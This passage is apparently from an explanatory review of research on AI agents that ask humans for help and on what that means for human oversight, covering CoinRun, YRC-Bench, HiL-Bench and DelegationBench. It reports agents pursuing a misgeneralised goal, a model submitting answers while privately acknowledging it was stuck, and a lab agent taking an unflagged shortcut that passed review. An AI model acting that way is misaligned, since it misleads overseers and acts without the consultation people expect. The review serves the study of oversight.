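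The training also needs a simulated assistant because it ran for 50,000 rounds with batches of 32, far more than a person could assist with. In the dissertation, Nguyen calls the agents "highly inefficient" and attributes this to their lack of basic knowledge about the world, human behaviour and language.

Large pretrained models have much of that knowledge, and later systems use them to ask questions in ordinary sentences. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a model that handles images and text. In its example, a household robot has to fetch a cup and should identify the right one with as few questions as possible, perhaps by asking whether the cup is red and then whether it is on the kitchen counter. HARI's robot could only have asked for a better description of the goal.

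HARI's results also show why success at navigation is a poor measure of how well a robot asks questions. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the questions without navigation. The model gets a description, such as "bed next to a wooden nightstand", and a series of pictures in which several similar beds come before the right one. For each picture, it can accept the bed, reject it or question a simulated user who can see the target. One wrong decision ends the test.

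Zorzi and colleagues trained a small model for this using questions written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The small model therefore learns by copying, which HARI was meant to avoid, although it copies an AI model instead of a human. The original objection to copying may still apply in a weaker form, because a question that resolves a large model's uncertainty will not always resolve a small one's.

HARI's robot also does not keep what people tell it after a task ends. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that future agents should learn from the answers. Sheng and colleagues have since built a robot that stores pictures, maps, and its conversations, along with the places those conversations concern. In places the robot had visited before, these memories raised its score from 82.2% to 93.3% on a measure that combines success with the directness of the route.

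## What asking for help can and cannot do for human oversight

Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé open the ICML paper with a safety argument. They call agents that don't consult humans "highly unsafe", because such agents can make serious mistakes without warning. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that an agent is safe because it can ask. A request prevents a mistake only if four things happen:

- The agent notices that it is out of its depth.
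- Its training has made asking worthwhile.
- The person who receives the request can answer it well.
- The agent acts on the answer.

The classifier in HANNA's robot missed more than half of the cases in which the robot was lost. Nguyen's later research examines a harder case, in which the agent pursues the wrong goal without being lost.

### A game agent that ignored the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used CoinRun, a video game in which a character must reach a coin without hitting a monster. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent jumped over it and carried on to the right-hand wall. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. It is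 a dangerous result of distribution shift because the agent still looks competent.

The agent could ask an expert, a second agent trained with coins in varied places. The expert then chose the action for that step, so the agent had no directions to misread. The agent used one of five measures of its uncertainty to decide when to ask. Under one measure, it asked whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold taken from its training runs. Changing the threshold changed how often it asked, so Trinh and colleagues could compare methods at equal rates of asking.

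All five measures did better than no help, even when requests were rare. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. Asking at random steps did better than any of the five measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests also come early in a level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin.

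It makes sense that the five measures are weak, since action probabilities can show that an agent is unsure how to pursue its goal, but not that the goal is wrong. An agent that has learned to run right still assigns high probability to its next move as it passes the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, a program that learns what training situations look like and flags anything different. When given the raw picture, it barely beat the five measures, possibly because the coin covers so few pixels. It did better when given the agent's internal state, the numbers the network computes from the picture shortly before choosing an action. Even then, it only matched asking at random, and its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

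To find out why, they trained two more help-request policies on the test levels, which a developer could not normally do. Both did far better than every other method. The policy that received the picture asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's internal state asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of steps) than when it was absent (13.4%). It asked near ledges, where many coins happened to be.

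Trinh and colleagues infer that the internal state did not represent the coin. During training, running right always led to the reward, so the network did not need to represent the coin. If they are right, no threshold on this agent's internal state would have made it ask at the right moment. The evidence comes from one game, but it shows a failure that better calibration alone would not fix.

### The same problem in 19 environments

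*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the YRC-Bench paper, compares 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and tasks for a simulated robot arm. At each step, a novice agent either acts or lets an expert act for it. The novice has mastered its training tasks, but the test tasks are different and it has never worked with the expert.

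Each step on which the expert acts earns

reward = R − α × R̄

where R is the environment's own reward, R̄ is roughly the average reward that the expert earns per step, and α is a price for help between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert typically earns 10 points in 50 steps, so that R̄ is 0.2. If α is 0.5, each step of help costs 0.1 points. Leaving the whole game to the expert scores 5, while winning with ten steps of help scores 9. The benchmark combines the results at several prices, since some people's time is worth more than others'.

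No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random at a preset rate again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Danesh and colleagues estimated what was possible by training policies on the test tasks with the expert present, which produced large improvements in 10 of the 19 environments.

They also investigated what limited the ordinary methods. Because the expert was unavailable in training, they had chosen between candidate policies using a simulation in which a deliberately undertrained agent stood in for the novice and the real novice stood in for the expert. Choosing under the true test conditions instead made little difference in most environments. The methods were limited more by considering only simple rules, such as asking for help when uncertainty passes a threshold.

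Results from 15 of the 19 environments also lend some support to the CoinRun diagnosis. In those environments, policies trained on the test tasks did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal state or action probabilities. Learning to do a task alone apparently gives an agent few usable signals of when it will fail. In the published version, Danesh and colleagues describe recognising likely failure as "a critical component of AI safety".

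### Language models and missing information

The agents in those experiments were mostly small networks, each with a narrow task. Tu Trinh, who led the CoinRun study, later helped lead a test of language-model agents at the company Scale AI. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) adapted 300 software and database tasks so that each had three to five gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing. One task is to count "quick pit stops", but "quick" is never defined. Others contain contradictory instructions.

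The agent can ask a simulated human for missing details. The simulated human is a language model that supplies a detail only if the question targets it. Many gaps become apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could not explore the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could.

In April 2026, four leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the details from the start. When they had to decide whether to ask, they solved 4–24%, even though a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The GPT models seldom asked and built on false assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more often about databases, but many of its questions were too broad. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted an answer instead of asking.

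Models have improved greatly since then. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 there but scored 24% in April, so the leaderboard and the April results are not fully comparable. Still, the two leading models score about twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard, and roughly as high as the April models did with full information.

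This is strong evidence that agents can get much better at asking for missing details, but the conditions are favourable. The instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it cannot resolve. An undefined term is also easier to notice than a wrong goal because it leaves the task visibly incomplete, whereas nothing in CoinRun stopped the agent from running right.

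### Asking for permission

An agent can have all the information it needs for a task and still lack permission to act. Someone who says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder" probably won't mind if the agent moves a thumbnail to the Trash, but may want to be asked before it deletes anything permanently.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios of this kind. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the action could be undone or whether the user had requested it. In the main test, the model judged a proposed action. In a follow-up with 48 of the scenarios, it had to do the task itself using simulated tools.

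Every model paused to ask less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% to 4.2%. Its judgements had also agreed with the human annotators' more often than any other model's, so that agreement gave little assurance about what it would do.

The cause is unclear because several things changed at once. When acting, the models did not see the proposed action and had to construct their own. They always had a tool for asking questions, but nothing reminded them that permission might matter. The human judgments used as a reference are also limited because they came from three computer science students who often disagreed.

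Pochampally found that models did much better when the rules were explicit. Three of the models received written policies that settled when to act and when to ask, and their balanced accuracy was between 97.3% and 100%. They made six errors, all unnecessary questions. Agents can thus be very reliable at following explicit rules about when to consult a person, even if they are unreliable at guessing when that person wants to be consulted.

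### What the training rewards

None of the objectives in the three papers accounts for harm done during the task or for whether a person wants to be consulted, so training gives the robot no incentive to ask before doing something destructive that brings it closer to the mug.

Adding harm to the objective would help to some extent. In the earlier hallway example, a wrong turn adds 20 steps and an interruption is as bad as 5 steps. If the robot is 99% sure of the way, asking saves an average of only 0.2 steps, so it should walk on. If a wrong turn also did damage as bad as 1,000 steps, asking would save the equivalent of about 10 steps, so the robot should ask. But at 99.9% confidence, asking would save only about 1, and the robot should again walk on. This calculation uses the robot's own confidence, so if that confidence is misplaced, the robot will not ask when it needs help.

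Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the difficulty. The CoinRun agent could already reach the coin in its training levels, so help would have added little there. If each request had carried a penalty during that training, the agent would probably have learned to almost never ask. VNLA and HANNA had a milder version of this problem in their training houses.

Another approach is to reward good questions directly. Trinh and colleagues did this in HiL-Bench with Qwen3 32B, a model much smaller than the leading ones. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received a reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. If we ignore that final reward, a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant.

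They measured the result with a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about. An agent that needs 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also solved more tasks, and training on one kind of task improved its questions on the other.

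So agents can be trained to ask for help, and part of that skill carries over to new kinds of work. But the training depends on knowing which questions to reward. Trinh and colleagues knew this because annotators had created every gap deliberately, whereas nobody has a list of the mistakes that developers failed to foresee.

### The person who answers

No live person answered requests in the three papers. The later tests also used substitutes. CoinRun and YRC-Bench used trained agents or programs, HiL-Bench used a language model, and DelegationBench used a fixed "yes". These substitutes were always available and did not tire from repeated requests.

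Supervising an agent takes more than answering its requests for help. Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They argue that a supervisor has to understand what the system can do, observe what it is doing, have real control over it and intervene in time. A well-timed request helps the supervisor intervene in time and shows them where to look, but they still need enough background to give a good answer.

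That background can be hard to get. In one example that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone asked to approve a step near the end would have to read much of that record or trust the agents' account of it. HARI's requests were easier to answer, because a person who knows the house can say what is next to the sink without studying the robot's history.

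An agent can fail to notice a problem that its human supervisor would also miss. In one laboratory case, an agent had to calculate the average speed of each fruit fly in a group and then average those figures. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and the result happened to be close enough to the correct one to pass. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. The agent did not flag a problem, and a supervisor who saw only the final numbers would probably have approved them.

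Passi and Singh also warn that supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Frequent approval requests could make this worse if the supervisor lacks the time or information to evaluate them.

### Acting on the answer

Following advice was a bigger obstacle for HANNA's and HARI's robots than deciding when or what to ask. Current language models follow simple answers much more reliably. In DelegationBench, Pochampally replied to the models' questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models took the action after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission. They took it after only a third of questions about timing, which is reasonable because "yes" doesn't answer a question about when to act.

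Approval is an easy test, however, because it lets the agent continue with what it just proposed. For oversight, it matters more whether the agent stops after a "no" or changes course after an answer that contradicts its assumptions, and the fixed "yes" could not test either.

### Who decides when to look

A help-request policy lets the agent decide when to involve a human, which seems to put the agent in charge of its own supervision. Nguyen, Dey, Brockett and Dolan reply in the CVPR paper that the policy reduces the work of watching the agent, and that the human can still intervene without being asked.

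This defence of requests is fair when they add to supervision, but weaker if people stop watching because they expect the agent to ask. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it, and that people can become complacent about an agent that is usually right.

Leaving it entirely to people to decide when an agent needs help has problems too. Danesh and colleagues decided against using human judgement as the standard for YRC-Bench because they thought people would struggle to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help. Constant monitoring would also remove much of the benefit of delegating the work.

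People can instead decide in advance when the agent must stop, for example before it deletes a file or spends money. The DelegationBench results suggest that current models would follow such rules well, and software can enforce some of the rules by withholding access until a person approves. But the rules only cover dangers someone has anticipated.

Spot checks could catch some of the problems an agent doesn't notice. Asking for help at random did surprisingly well in CoinRun and YRC-Bench, and it doesn't depend on the agent detecting a problem. Inspecting an agent's work at random moments has the same advantage, but a human may need time to work out what has gone wrong, whereas the experts in those experiments could supply a good action immediately. The agent's own requests are most useful alongside such checks, for the problems it notices between them.
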